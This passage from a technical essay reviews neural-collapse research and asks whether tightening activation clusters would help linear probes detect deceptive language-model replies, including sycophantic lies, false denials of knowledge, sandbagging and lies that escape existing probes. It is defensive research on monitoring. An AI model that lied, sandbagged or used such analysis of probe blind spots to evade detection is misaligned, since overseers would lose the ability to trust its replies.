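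Papers also use the name for a simpler quantity. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) computes tr(S_b)/tr(S_w), the total scatter between classes divided by the total scatter within them. For two classes of equal size, this is 1/(4 × CDNV), so it has the same limitation as CDNV. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) warns of this limitation in a similar score. Two layers can have the same score yet differ in how well a linear probe could separate the classes, because a few extreme dimensions dominate the total spread.

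Effective rank measures something else, roughly how many directions the activations use. Take the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the activations along their principal axes, and divide each by the total to get shares pᵢ. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Effective rank equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction, and equals the number of dimensions when the variance is the same in all of them (*ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure*, 2026).

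Papers calculate effective rank in different ways. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) describes two versions. RankMe uses the singular values without first subtracting the mean from the data, while the other version subtracts the mean and squares the singular values. If the singular values are 10 and 1, squaring alone lowers the effective rank from 1.36 to 1.06.

A more basic limitation is that effective rank doesn't use the labels. A value near 1 could mean that honest and deceptive replies have each shrunk to a single point, or that one nuisance feature, such as length, varies far more than everything else. The table compares the measures on the three examples, with effective rank calculated over both classes together.

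| Measure | Wide across the line | Wide along the line | Formality example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDNV | 9.01 | 9.01 | 1.00 |
| Directional CDNV | 0.01 | 9.00 | 0.36 |
| Best Fisher ratio | 100 | 0.11 | infinite |
| Effective rank | 1.14 | 1.01 | 1.43 |
| AUROC, difference of means | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Directional CDNV is the best guide to how well a difference-of-means probe will perform on the data used to compute the means. The Fisher ratio is the best guide for a probe whose direction can differ from the difference of means. Neither measure uses information about where replies from a new kind of deception fall.

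### Do language models collapse?

A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary. Each class is the set of positions in a text that have the same next token.

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) was an early test of whether these classes collapse. It lists four conditions that usually accompany collapse, none of which language modelling meets: few classes, equal class sizes, unambiguous labels and training well past zero error. The dataset of simple children's stories had 29,233 different tokens, far more than the models had dimensions, and some were much more common than others. The same context can also have different continuations. More than half of the sequences opened with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those had a comma next.

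The models were small, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. Larger models and longer training reduced the spread within classes and made the class means more evenly spaced, but the output weights did not line up with those means. Models with less spread also predicted new text better. Part of that link remained across 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of their training data, but it was weak (R² = 0.19, p = 0.0485).

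The trend with model size is less secure, because Wu and Papyan divided CDNV by an extra squared distance. The result depends on the length of the activations, so it can change simply because wider models have longer ones. Abrahao used the same variant in an earlier draft and found a 145-fold improvement with model size, then attributed a factor of 64 to the models' widths. With the standard CDNV, Abrahao's trend was flat or slightly reversed. Wu and Papyan's models varied in width by a factor of 16, so width may also explain some of their trend. Their comparison of 21 equally wide models doesn't have this problem.

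Abrahao's later version avoids it by using shares of the total variance. It covers 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and takes activations from near the last layer. Abrahao grouped the tokens into ten broad categories according to their mean activations and split the variance into three parts:

| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
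|---|---|---|
| Different contexts with the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

GPT-2 XL is an outlier because its category means lie almost on a single line. In the other models, most of the variance is between contexts that lead to the same token, which neural collapse would remove. The shares of variance changed little when the number of tokens rose from about 500 to more than 24,000, and they showed no consistent trend with model size.

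These models are far from collapse in the ordinary sense. The standard CDNV between categories was 3.3 to 9.9 in every model except GPT-2 XL. The clusters could still be tight along the lines between category means, as they are in the first two-dimensional example, which has a CDNV of 9.

Clustering finds groups in any stretched cloud of points, so Abrahao also ran the same procedure on random clouds with the same covariance as the activations. On a measure that compares the learned grouping with a shuffled one, the real clusters were better than the random ones by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.75. This comparison is strict, because the covariance already reflects some of the real structure, but it is a reason for caution when interpreting clusters in a model's activations.

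### A floor on within-category spread

These results may mean that language models would collapse if they trained for longer. Abrahao argues that they can't collapse fully, because the spread stores information they need.

A category might contain just two tokens, "he" and "she". The model's output layer has a vector for each, and u is the difference between them. Given that the next token is one of the two, the model's probability for "he" is a logistic function of u · x plus a constant, where x is the activation. If the right choice depends on the context, this probability has to vary between contexts, which requires u · x, and therefore x, to vary too.

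To turn this into a number, let q be the average probability of "he", and let I be the information that the context gives about which token comes next, as the model sees it. Let R be an upper limit on the length of u. The proof first shows that a given amount of information requires a certain variance in the probability. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so the variance of u · x must be at least 16 times the variance of the probability. The activations therefore satisfy

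within-category spread ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

Suppose half the contexts give "he" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Then q is 0.5 and I is about 0.37 (in natural units), so with R = 1 the spread must be at least 1.47. If the context didn't affect the probability, I would be 0 and the lower bound on the spread would disappear.

Abrahao checked the inequality on the variance of u · x for 286 pairs of tokens in four models. It held every time, but the typical variance was 21 times the minimum the inequality allows, so that minimum is too low to explain how much spread the models have.

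The proof covers only categories with two tokens. Abrahao conjectures a similar result for larger categories, but expects the floor to be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for categories of about 500 tokens. The inequality sets a minimum for the spread, not for its ratio to the distance between classes, so on its own it would allow CDNV to approach zero if the category means moved far enough apart. It rules out collapse to a point, but a model could still have fairly tight clusters.

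Abrahao found better evidence that information shapes the spread in practice by measuring how far apart the token means lie within each category. The means were farther apart in categories where the context gave more information about the choice of token, for all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories. One model's information estimates also predicted the distances in another model, so the two measurements are unlikely to agree only because they come from the same network. Total within-category spread showed no such pattern.

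### Category structure during training

Categories also tighten unevenly as a language model trains. In the six sizes of Pythia model that Abrahao analysed, the share of variance between categories started at about 3%, jumped between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand steps, and fell to about 6% by steps 4,000 to 32,000. It then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six. Pythia-6.9B recovered only slightly and Pythia-1B not at all, for reasons Abrahao could not identify.

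Abrahao then fixed four criteria in advance and tested them on OLMo-2-1B, a model from a different family. The results met three. The share between categories was 20% after about 1 billion tokens of training, 8% after 21 billion and 12% after 1.3 trillion. It fell to 11% by 4 trillion tokens, so the recovery did not continue.

Models trained on artificial languages can behave quite differently. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small models on tasks such as predicting "red circle" from a description of a small, dark red circle. Early in training, examples that shared a colour or shape clustered together. With enough capacity and training time, this clustering faded and the activations approached neural collapse, where an example's position depends only on its output label.

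The difference probably comes from the tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' first experiment, the models were trained on the same 800 examples for thousands of rounds, and each example had one correct label. Ordinary text is ambiguous, and language models are usually trained on it only a few times. The artificial tasks show that a network can lose meaningful categories under some conditions, but the OLMo and Pythia results are better evidence of what happens in real language models.

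### Honest and deceptive are not next tokens

None of these experiments measured honest and deceptive replies. The classes in Abrahao's study are tokens and groups of tokens, which a language model learns to tell apart because it has to predict them. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text, does not label which statements are lies. A model may still represent the difference between honest and deceptive statements, because doing so helps it predict what a character says next, but the training objective does not directly push the two classes apart.

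Complete collapse onto next tokens could even make deception harder to detect. In the earlier example, the lies and honest replies consist of exactly the same sentence denying knowledge, so the next token at each position within it is the same in both groups. If the activations depended only on the next token, they would be identical too, and no probe could tell a lie from an honest reply. Whatever a probe detects in such replies must come from the variance between contexts with the same next token, which is the largest share of the variance in Abrahao's data.

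This concern applies mainly to the last layers. Zhao and colleagues found that the geometry of output labels was generally strongest near the output, while other structure could stay visible in earlier layers. Deception probes, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues', usually use layers well before the end. Abrahao took measurements near the last layer and tested no models trained to follow instructions, so the results may not apply to the activations that deception probes use.

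### What could tighten honest and deceptive clusters

Developers could train a model further on honesty labels by adding a classifier for honest and deceptive replies and updating the whole model. They would have two classes, which they could make equal in size, and could train until the classifier reached zero error. These conditions would be much closer to those of image classification. The BERT results suggest that a training run of ordinary length wouldn't produce full collapse, but it could still reduce the spread within each class.

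Fine-tuning on the replies themselves, without a classifier, has less predictable effects. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) found that activations after such fine-tuning were close to rank 1 in Llama and Qwen models but had much higher ranks in Gemma models.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, doesn't necessarily make activations cluster more tightly. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank through several stages of training. They associate two common forms of post-training, imitation of example answers and direct preference optimization (which uses pairs of better and worse answers), with "entropy-seeking" dynamics, their term for activations spreading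 over more directions. But effective rank doesn't use labels, so honest and deceptive replies could each cluster more tightly relative to the gap between them while the activations as a whole spread out.

The most direct method is to add a loss that rewards clustering. Luthra, Yang and Galanti analysed a contrastive loss that makes two versions of the same example similar and pushes examples with different labels apart. Although this loss doesn't explicitly pull different examples of a class together, they proved that at its minimum every example in a class has the same activation and the class means are evenly spaced. With two classes, all the activations lie at two opposite points.

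The proof treats each activation as a vector that training can move freely. A real network has to compute its activations from text, so its loss may stay well above the minimum, especially if the developer also wants it to keep predicting text well. The loss also requires labels, so it can directly tighten clusters only for the kinds of deception the developer already has examples of.

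## The argument that tighter clusters help with new classes

Tightening the clusters for known kinds of deception helps with a new kind only if the new kind's cluster becomes tighter too. In 2021, Galanti and colleagues argued that tightness does carry over to new classes in image classifiers. They wanted to explain few-shot learning, in which a network trained to recognize one set of objects learns to recognize others from a handful of labelled pictures.

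### From training classes to new ones

In this setting, a developer trains a network on many classes and then freezes everything except the last layer. For each new task, they fit a new last layer to a few labelled examples. The simplest version averages the activations of each class's labelled examples, then assigns each unlabelled example to the class with the nearest average. With two classes, this is a difference-of-means probe with a cutoff halfway between the averages.

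The argument has three steps:

1. If classes are tight on the training examples, they are also tight on new examples of the same classes, provided each class has many training examples.
2. If the training classes are tight, new classes are tight too, provided there are many training classes and all the classes are random draws from the same source.
3. If the new classes are tight, a classifier fitted to a few labelled examples of them makes few errors.

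Galanti and colleagues proved a bound for each step. For new examples, CDNV exceeds its training value by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples per class. To get to new classes, they treated whole classes as data points. A classifier trained on many pictures tends to work on another picture from the same source, and in the same way a network that has tightened many classes tends to tighten another class from the same source. With high probability,

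expected CDNV of two new classes ≤ average CDNV of the training classes + gap

where the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√l for l training classes. Going from 5 training classes to 60 cuts it by a factor of about 3.5. The gap grows without limit if any two classes can have nearly the same mean.

For k new classes with n labelled examples each, the error rate then satisfies

error ≤ 16(k − 1) × CDNV × (1 + 1/n)

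With two classes, a CDNV of 0.01 and five labelled examples per class, the error rate is at most 19%. More labels barely improve this bound, because its last factor never falls below 1. If each cloud is equally wide in every direction, the last factor becomes 1/p + 1/n, where p is the number of dimensions, and extra labels lower the bound much more.

The general formula is useful only for very tight clusters. With two classes and five labeled examples each, it guarantees better-than-chance accuracy only if CDNV is below 0.026. In all but one of Abrahao's language models, the CDNV between token categories was at least 3.3.

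The step to new classes also had a flaw, because one pair of classes with nearly identical means can make the expected CDNV enormous even if the classifier does well on almost every other pair. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, avoided this by bounding the few-shot error directly from the CDNV of the training classes, plus terms that shrink as m and l grow. They call the result a proof of concept and admit that the bounds are typically loose. Because of the constants in the proof, one term alone is at least about 3,500 with two new classes and two training classes, and still above 1,500 with 60 training classes, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The theory therefore supports the trend that more training classes should help, but it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

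### What the few-shot experiments found

The better evidence is experimental. Galanti and colleagues trained image classifiers on up to 64 classes, froze the classifiers, and fitted a new last layer for each task, which had five new classes. They tested each new layer on 100 more images per class and averaged the accuracy over 100 random tasks. Guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| Dataset | New classes | One label per class | Five labels per class |
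|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 20 held-out classes | 58.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-FS | Random split of 100 classes | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| FC-100 | The same 100 classes, split by broader group | 45.0% | 57.2% |

These results are good for such a simple method. On FC-100 with one label, it beat the best specialized few-shot algorithm in the comparison, which scored 41.1%. On Mini-ImageNet with five labels, the best score was 82.1%, from a method that also fits a classifier to a pretrained network.

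CIFAR-FS and FC-100 can be usefully compared because both take their classes from an older dataset, CIFAR-100. In CIFAR-FS, the new classes are a random sample of all the classes, as the theory requires. In FC-100, they come from broader groups left out of training, and accuracy is about 24 points lower. Part of the drop is probably because the 20 new classes in FC-100 come from only four groups, so they resemble each other more and are harder to tell apart. Still, a new kind of deception is more like a new group than a new class from a familiar group.

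The researchers also varied the number of training classes from 5 to 60. Adding classes made the task harder, which loosened the training clusters, but the clusters for new classes became tighter and few-shot accuracy rose. The networks with the tightest training clusters tended to have the loosest clusters on new classes. Within a single training run, the clusters for training classes and new classes mostly tightened together. Across runs, the breadth of the training data mattered more than how tight the training clusters were.

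In the follow-up experiments, Galanti and colleagues found that accuracy on new classes peaked within a run near the point where those classes formed their tightest clusters, after about 16,000 training steps on CIFAR-FS and 20,000 on Mini-ImageNet. Further training loosened the clusters slightly and made accuracy slightly worse.

The bound doesn't explain the accuracies in the table. CDNV on the new classes levelled off above 1, and for five classes with five labels each, a CDNV of 1 gives an error bound of 76.8, though an error rate can't exceed 1. The experiments do show that tighter new classes consistently correlate with better few-shot accuracy.

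### Tightness on the training classes as a predictor

A developer would like to predict transfer to new classes from the training classes alone. Measures of collapse predict it poorly, and by the most reliable of them, more collapse goes with worse transfer.

Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, proposed a measure called the variability collapse index, or VCI. Let Σ_B be the covariance of the class means, as before, and Σ_T the covariance of all the activations together. Then

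VCI = 1 − tr(Σ_T†Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B)

A VCI of 0 means that the classes have collapsed in every direction that matters to a linear classifier. For two classes of equal size, VCI equals 4/(4 + J), where J is the best Fisher ratio. VCI is therefore 0.04 for the earlier example whose clouds are wide perpendicular to the line between the means, and 0.97 for the one whose clouds are wide along it. Stretching or skewing the activation space can change CDNV, but it doesn't change VCI or the best loss a linear probe can reach without a penalty on its weights.

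Xu and Liu trained two series of image classifiers on ImageNet, changing one training setting in each series, and fitted linear probes to ten other datasets. When they varied the temperature of the output layer, more collapse on ImageNet went with worse transfer, whichever measure of collapse they used. When they varied a penalty on the similarity of examples within a class, this relationship reversed for the three older measures. VCI was the only measure for which less collapse went with better transfer in both series.

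The transfer score is accuracy on the other datasets minus accuracy on ImageNet, both as log odds. A network that collapsed more and did better on ImageNet would therefore get a lower score even if its accuracy elsewhere stayed the same, so the correlation between collapse and lower scores partly reflects higher accuracy on ImageNet rather than lower accuracy on the other datasets.

These results don't contradict the few-shot experiments, because the two sets of experiments measured different clusters. Tight clusters on the *new* classes accompany good transfer almost by definition. But developers can produce tight clusters only on the *training* classes, and those predict transfer poorly.

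### Only the spread along the line

CDNV makes the guarantee weaker than it has to be, because it counts spread in directions the classifier ignores. In their 2026 paper, Luthra and colleagues replaced it with directional CDNV. For two classes with equal spread and at least ten labelled examples each,

error ≤ 4 × directional CDNV + correction

where the correction shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows.

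The factor of 4 arises because the classifier's cutoff is halfway between the two class means. If the developer knows both means exactly, the classifier gets an example wrong only if the example falls at least half the distance from its own mean towards the other. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity with a given variance can be that far from its mean. If D is the directional CDNV, the error rate is at most 4D/(1 + 4D), which is 3.8% for D = 0.01. Real error rates can be much lower. At D = 0.01 the cutoff is five standard deviations from the class mean, so if the clouds are bell-shaped, the classifier makes fewer than one error in a million. But without some assumption about the shape of the clouds, no smaller factor is possible.

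Luthra and colleagues tested this on image models trained without labels. During training, directional CDNV fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13. On two-class tasks, the new bound followed the measured error fairly closely. It dropped below 50% with a moderate number of labels, while an earlier directional bound did not.

Only the spread along the line matters once the developer knows where the line is. With few labels, the developer has to estimate the line, and spread in other directions makes the estimate worse. The correction is at least 16 × CDNV² / n, which can be large. In the earlier example with a CDNV of 9.01 and a directional CDNV of 0.01, the bound falls below 50% only after about 3,650 labelled examples per class. The spread also hurts actual performance. With five labelled examples per class, the estimated difference of means usually tilts so far towards the nuisance direction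 that its AUROC is typically about 0.57, although the true line gives almost perfect scores. A method that corrects for within-class spread, such as linear discriminant analysis, would do much better in this example, which has only two dimensions.

The same amount of spread does little harm if it is distributed evenly over thousands of dimensions. For spherical Gaussian clusters in 8,192 dimensions with a CDNV of 8, a difference-of-means probe fitted to one labelled example of each class reaches an AUROC above 0.99, because the errors in so many directions mostly cancel. The number of labels a refitted probe needs therefore depends on whether a few nuisance features, such as length or format, account for most of the spread.

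The 2026 theorem applies to whichever classes the developer measures. It improves the last step of the 2021 argument, which says that a probe makes few errors on new classes if their clusters are tight. It does not link training classes to new ones, so it leaves open whether tightening the clusters for known kinds of deception would also tighten the cluster for an unknown kind.

### Applying the argument to deception

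Probes generalize easily from training replies to new replies of the same kind, as Al Zami and colleagues' Llama probes did on their own datasets. However, clusters do loosen somewhat on new data. Kothapalli (2022) observed in the review *Neural Collapse* that CDNV in the Mini-ImageNet runs was about ten times higher on test pictures than on training pictures.

The argument is much harder to defend for new kinds of deception. A network trained on honesty labels has two classes, so it has only one pair to learn from. Other things being equal, the gap in the 2021 bound is then about 5.5 times as large as with 60 classes. A developer could get more classes by labelling each kind of deception, and its honest counterpart, separately. Hollinsworth and colleagues' 28 families of data would give 56 classes, nearly as many as in the largest image experiments. But the network would then learn to separate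 the kinds of deception from each other as well as from honest replies, rather than to pull all lies into one cluster.

Training on more classes wouldn't be enough if the new kinds of deception came from a different source. Kothapalli points out that the guarantee covers only training and new classes drawn from a common source, and kinds of deception are not randomly drawn from one. Natarajan and colleagues took their 16 types from a taxonomy published in 1991, long before language models, and researchers produce many other datasets by prompting a model to lie in ways they have already thought of. A new kind might appear because a new training method happened to reward it, or because the existing probe misses it. If a developer removes every form of deception the probe catches, the remaining forms are a sample selected for escaping the probe.

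Even if all of this went well, the argument would not cover a frozen probe. Under the theorems, the developer can fit a new classifier to the new classes. They guarantee that two new clusters are tight and far apart, but not that the line joining them points the same way as the line joining the old clusters.

Suppose every cluster has collapsed to a point. The known honest replies sit at (−1, 0) and the known lies at (1, 0), so the frozen probe uses only the first coordinate. The new honest replies sit at (0, −1) and the new lies at (0, 1). A refitted probe needs only one example of each new class to separate them perfectly, but the frozen probe gives every new reply a score of 0, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the new lies instead sit at (−0.1, 1) and the new honest replies at (0.1, −1), every lie scores below every honest reply and the AUROC is 0. If the new lies sit at (0.1, 1) and the new honest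 replies at (−0.1, −1), the AUROC is 1. Because the clusters are points, a slight misalignment is enough to reverse the ranking completely, and CDNV is 0 for every pair of classes in all three cases.

### When two kinds of deception would be independent

Luthra and colleagues also proved a result about the angle between two lines. Suppose every example has two labels, each label splits the examples in half, and knowing one label reveals nothing about the other. In their synthetic experiment, the labels included the colour and the shape of an object in a picture. If the two pairs of class means are equally far apart, then

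|cosine between the two lines| ≤ 2√D

where D is the smaller of the two directional CDNVs, taking the looser class for each label. For D = 0.01, the cosine is at most 0.2, so the lines are at least 78 degrees apart.

Red objects include both circles and squares, so if the line for shape pointed partly along the line for colour, changing a red circle into a red square would move the activation along the colour line. Half the red objects would then sit on one side of the red mean and half on the other, which is the within-class spread that directional CDNV measures. When this spread is small, shape can't move activations far along the colour line. In the experiment, the lines for different labels overlapped substantially before training and were nearly at right angles afterwards.

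If two kinds of deception met these conditions, tightening their clusters would push their lines apart, and a frozen probe for one would pick up little of the other's line. A developer would want tighter clusters to have the opposite effect.

Whether they meet the conditions depends on which replies are collected as well as on the kinds of deception. In a test where a model has to comment on a user's essay and also say whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, it might flatter the user or not, and might falsely deny knowledge or not. If all four combinations were equally common, the two labels would be independent.

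Ordinary deception datasets don't look like this, because most replies contain at most one kind of lie. If a third of the replies are sycophantic lies, a third are false denials and a third are honest, then a reply that is a sycophantic lie is never a false denial. The labels are neither independent nor balanced, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply if a model tends to tell both kinds of lie in the same situations, as it might if both had the same motive. The lines could then be closely aligned however tight the clusters were. Instructed and spontaneous lies seem to be such a case, since Luikham's probe transferred well from spontaneous lies to instructed ones.

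False denials of knowledge may contain two nearly independent features. Luikham cites Galeone and colleagues, who found that a model's direction for recognizing a subject was orthogonal to its direction for refusing to answer questions about it. A model can refuse or answer whether or not it recognizes the subject. A false "I do not know" combines recognition with something close to a refusal, while an honest one lacks the recognition. A probe trained to separate denials from answers could therefore learn the refusal direction, which would not help distinguish false denials from honest ones.

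Right angles alone are weak evidence that tightness had any effect, because two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.01. A single probe could still detect both kinds of deception. The direction halfway between two perpendicular lines has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which is enough if the clusters are tight. Training can find this direction only if it includes both kinds, and the resulting probe would still miss a third kind that has its own direction.

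### Cheap refitting

The remaining argument applies only after a developer has caught the first few examples of a new kind of deception. If the new lies and their honest counterparts form tight clusters, a few labeled examples could be enough to refit the probe. The developer wouldn't have to retrain the model or collect thousands of examples, and the probe could be in use again within hours.

This would be a real advantage, because refitting can help a lot. Yoo and Skapars' refitted probe did far better on sandbagging than their frozen one. But that comparison doesn't show how many labelled replies the probe needed, and the image experiments can't settle the question for lies. A direct test would tighten a language model's clusters on several kinds of deception, leave one kind out, and compare probes refitted on 1, 5, 20 and 100 labelled examples of it, with and without the tightening.

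Labels for deception are also less reliable than labels for pictures of dogs. If a quarter of the labels on a new kind of deception were wrong, roughly the share that Hopkins and colleagues' review changed, the chance that five labelled lies were all real lies would be 24%. Errors like these partly average out over hundreds of examples, but when there are only five, one or two wrong labels can turn the probe in the wrong direction, even if the clusters are perfectly tight.

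Refitting also works only if the new lies are still separate from honest replies after the clusters tighten. Training that pulls known lies into one cluster and honest replies into another has no labels for a kind of lie nobody has found yet, and it may put those lies in with the honest replies. Refitting would then fail with any number of labels, because the activations would no longer contain the difference.

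## The argument that tighter clusters hurt with new classes

The risk that training merges unseen kinds of lies with honest replies is one case of a more general problem. A new task may depend on differences between members of the same class, even though those differences are irrelevant to the old labels.

### What collapse removes

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 when the model follows an instruction to lie and −1 otherwise. The second is 1 when the model has a lot of information about the subject and −1 when it has little. A developer trains on instructed lies and honest answers. The second number is 1 for half of each group, so it is uncorrelated with the label.

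Later, the model starts claiming not to know things it knows. Nobody instructed it to lie, so a false "I do not know" sits at (−1, 1) and an honest one at (−1, −1). A frozen probe uses only the first number, so it gives both answers the same score and its AUROC is 0.5. Refitting the probe lets it use the second number, which separates them perfectly.

Suppose the developer had trained the model until the known classes collapsed to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and new replies collapsed in the same way. Both kinds of denial are then at (−1, 0), and the refitted probe's AUROC also drops to 0.5. The frozen probe's AUROC does not change, because that probe never used the second number.

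The collapse didn't help with known lies either. It lowered CDNV from 0.25 to 0, but directional CDNV was 0 before the collapse, so the probe already separated instructed lies perfectly. Luthra and colleagues require tightness only along the line between the class means, so a developer could in principle tighten the clusters only in that direction. The contrastive loss described earlier tightens them in every direction.

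In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran give a version of this argument for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Suppose a network learns only to tell animals from objects and maps every photograph to one of two points. A new classifier for the ten classes can assign only one class to each point, so it can get at most 20% of the photographs right.

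### Nine losses on the same network

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues ran a larger test of the effect of tightness in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020). They trained one type of network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using nine losses and eight runs of each. They then froze the networks and fitted new linear classifiers to eight other datasets.

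Their measure of tightness is class separation:

R² = 1 − (average distance between two images of the same class) / (average distance between any two images)

where distance means one minus the cosine between two activations. Full collapse gives a value of 1. Like CDNV, R² counts spread in every direction. The table shows five of the losses, with accuracy on ImageNet and on three of the other datasets.

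| Loss | R² | ImageNet | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (the usual choice) | 0.349 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Extra penalty on last-layer weights | 0.572 | 77.7% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 92.4% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

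The usual loss gave the loosest clusters and the lowest accuracy on ImageNet, but it transferred best to most other datasets. Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. None of the networks was close to full collapse. Even with squared error, the variance within classes was about 18% of the variance between them. Transfer can therefore get worse long before the clusters shrink to points.

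Switching between losses changes more than how tight the clusters are, so a second experiment is more convincing. Kornblith and colleagues kept cosine softmax and varied only its temperature, which controls how sharply the network favours one class. Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 77.5%, while class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on Cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Xu and Liu's transfer score could fall just because a network did better on ImageNet, but that can't explain the drop on Cars, since ImageNet accuracy barely changed.

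Tight clusters did help when the classes stayed the same. When the researchers discarded the last layer and relearned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40,000 other images, the usual loss did worst and the losses with tighter clusters did substantially better. Most of the alternative losses also did slightly better on sketches and other unusual pictures of ImageNet classes. Overlap between classes may explain why tighter clusters hurt so little on Pets in the table. Twenty-five of the 37 cat and dog breeds in Pets are ImageNet classes, while none of the 196 classes in Cars are.

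By analogy, tighter clusters should help a probe when known kinds of lie appear on a new topic, but should hurt refitting the probe when the model lies for a new motive or about a new kind of thing. The analogy is loose because a new kind of lie still shares the label "deceptive" with the old ones, whereas a model of car shares no label with anything in ImageNet.

The damage was also confined to the end of the network. The first two-thirds of the layers had similar activations whichever loss Kornblith and colleagues used. When they retrained the whole network on each new dataset, the choice of loss made little difference, with average accuracies between 85.1% and 86.4%. So a developer who tightens clusters in a language model's last layers could probably still refit a probe on an earlier layer. Tightening clusters in the middle layers, where deception probes usually work, would be riskier.

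### Two broad classes

Hui and colleagues also tested their argument by training one network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and another to tell animals from objects using eight of the CIFAR-10 classes. They saved copies at different stages of training, then retrained each copy to recognise the individual digits or the eight individual classes. The copies with tighter training clusters were less accurate after retraining.

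This is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment. The copies with tighter clusters had generally trained for longer, and long training could make a network harder to retrain for other reasons. Hui and colleagues also updated the whole network, whereas refitting a probe doesn't change the model. Linear classifiers on frozen activations did much worse, so they didn't report those results, but the poor performance suggests that the last layer had lost much of the information the new task needed.

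In Galanti and colleagues' few-shot experiments, long training lowered accuracy on new classes only slightly. But those networks learned up to 64 classes, and telling 64 kinds of object apart requires many details that a network with two classes can drop. Training on the labels "honest" and "deceptive" is closer to the two-class case.

### Collapse on training data and on new data

The 20% limit applies only if new photographs collapse, and so far they haven't. Hui and colleagues distinguish three kinds of collapse, all of which concern a fixed training set and unlimited training time:

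- Training collapse means that the training examples of each class converge to one point.
- Weak test collapse means that every new example lands on one of a few points, though possibly the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse means that every new example lands on the point for its correct class.

Strong test collapse is unrealistic because it would require a network trained on ten pictures to classify every new picture as well as the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, but it didn't happen in any of the paper's experiments, even when the training clusters shrank almost to points.

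This removes most of the apparent conflict with the positive theory. Galanti and colleagues claim that new examples form tighter clusters as the number of training examples grows. Hui and colleagues found the same when they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, although the training clusters were looser when training stopped. Training for longer on the same data, by contrast, mainly tightens the clusters of labeled training examples.

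Tight training clusters don't show that the labels are meaningful. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels and trained a network on the resulting 20 classes. The activations began to form ten clusters, matching the real classes, but ended up in 20. If a quarter of a developer's deception labels were wrong, a large enough network could still form tight clusters, with the mislabelled replies in the wrong ones.

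Harder tasks also leave more variation within classes. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in the original neural collapse experiments, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance fell to about 0.0001 on handwritten digits but stayed above 1 on ImageNet. Because deception is so varied, complete loss of within-class differences seems unlikely, and partial loss, as in Kornblith and colleagues' networks, is the more realistic concern.

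But loosening the training clusters helps only up to a point. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, trained networks on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested transfer to CIFAR-10. Looser clusters on the training classes went with better transfer until their measure of within-class spread reached about 1, where the relationship broke down. In another set of runs, the relationship still held at values above 2. An untrained network has very loose clusters and transfers badly, so there must be a turning point, but Li and colleagues found it hard to locate in advance.

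### Tight clusters that transferred well

A more recent experiment contradicts the simple version of the argument. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) developed a loss called NONL that brings image classifiers much closer to neural collapse. They compared NONL with cross-entropy and ETF+DR, an older method that fixes evenly spaced classifier weights before training. They then froze the networks and fitted new output layers to eight other datasets.

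| Loss | Distance between images of one class (CIFAR-100) | Average transfer score | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.05 | 67.0 | 25.9 |
| ETF+DR | 0.61 | 54.6 | 9.8 |
| NONL | 0.06 | 70.7 | 38.1 |

NONL had by far the tightest clusters and the best transfer, while ETF+DR had somewhat tighter clusters than cross-entropy but much worse transfer. The effect on new classes must therefore depend on how a method tightens clusters as well as how much.

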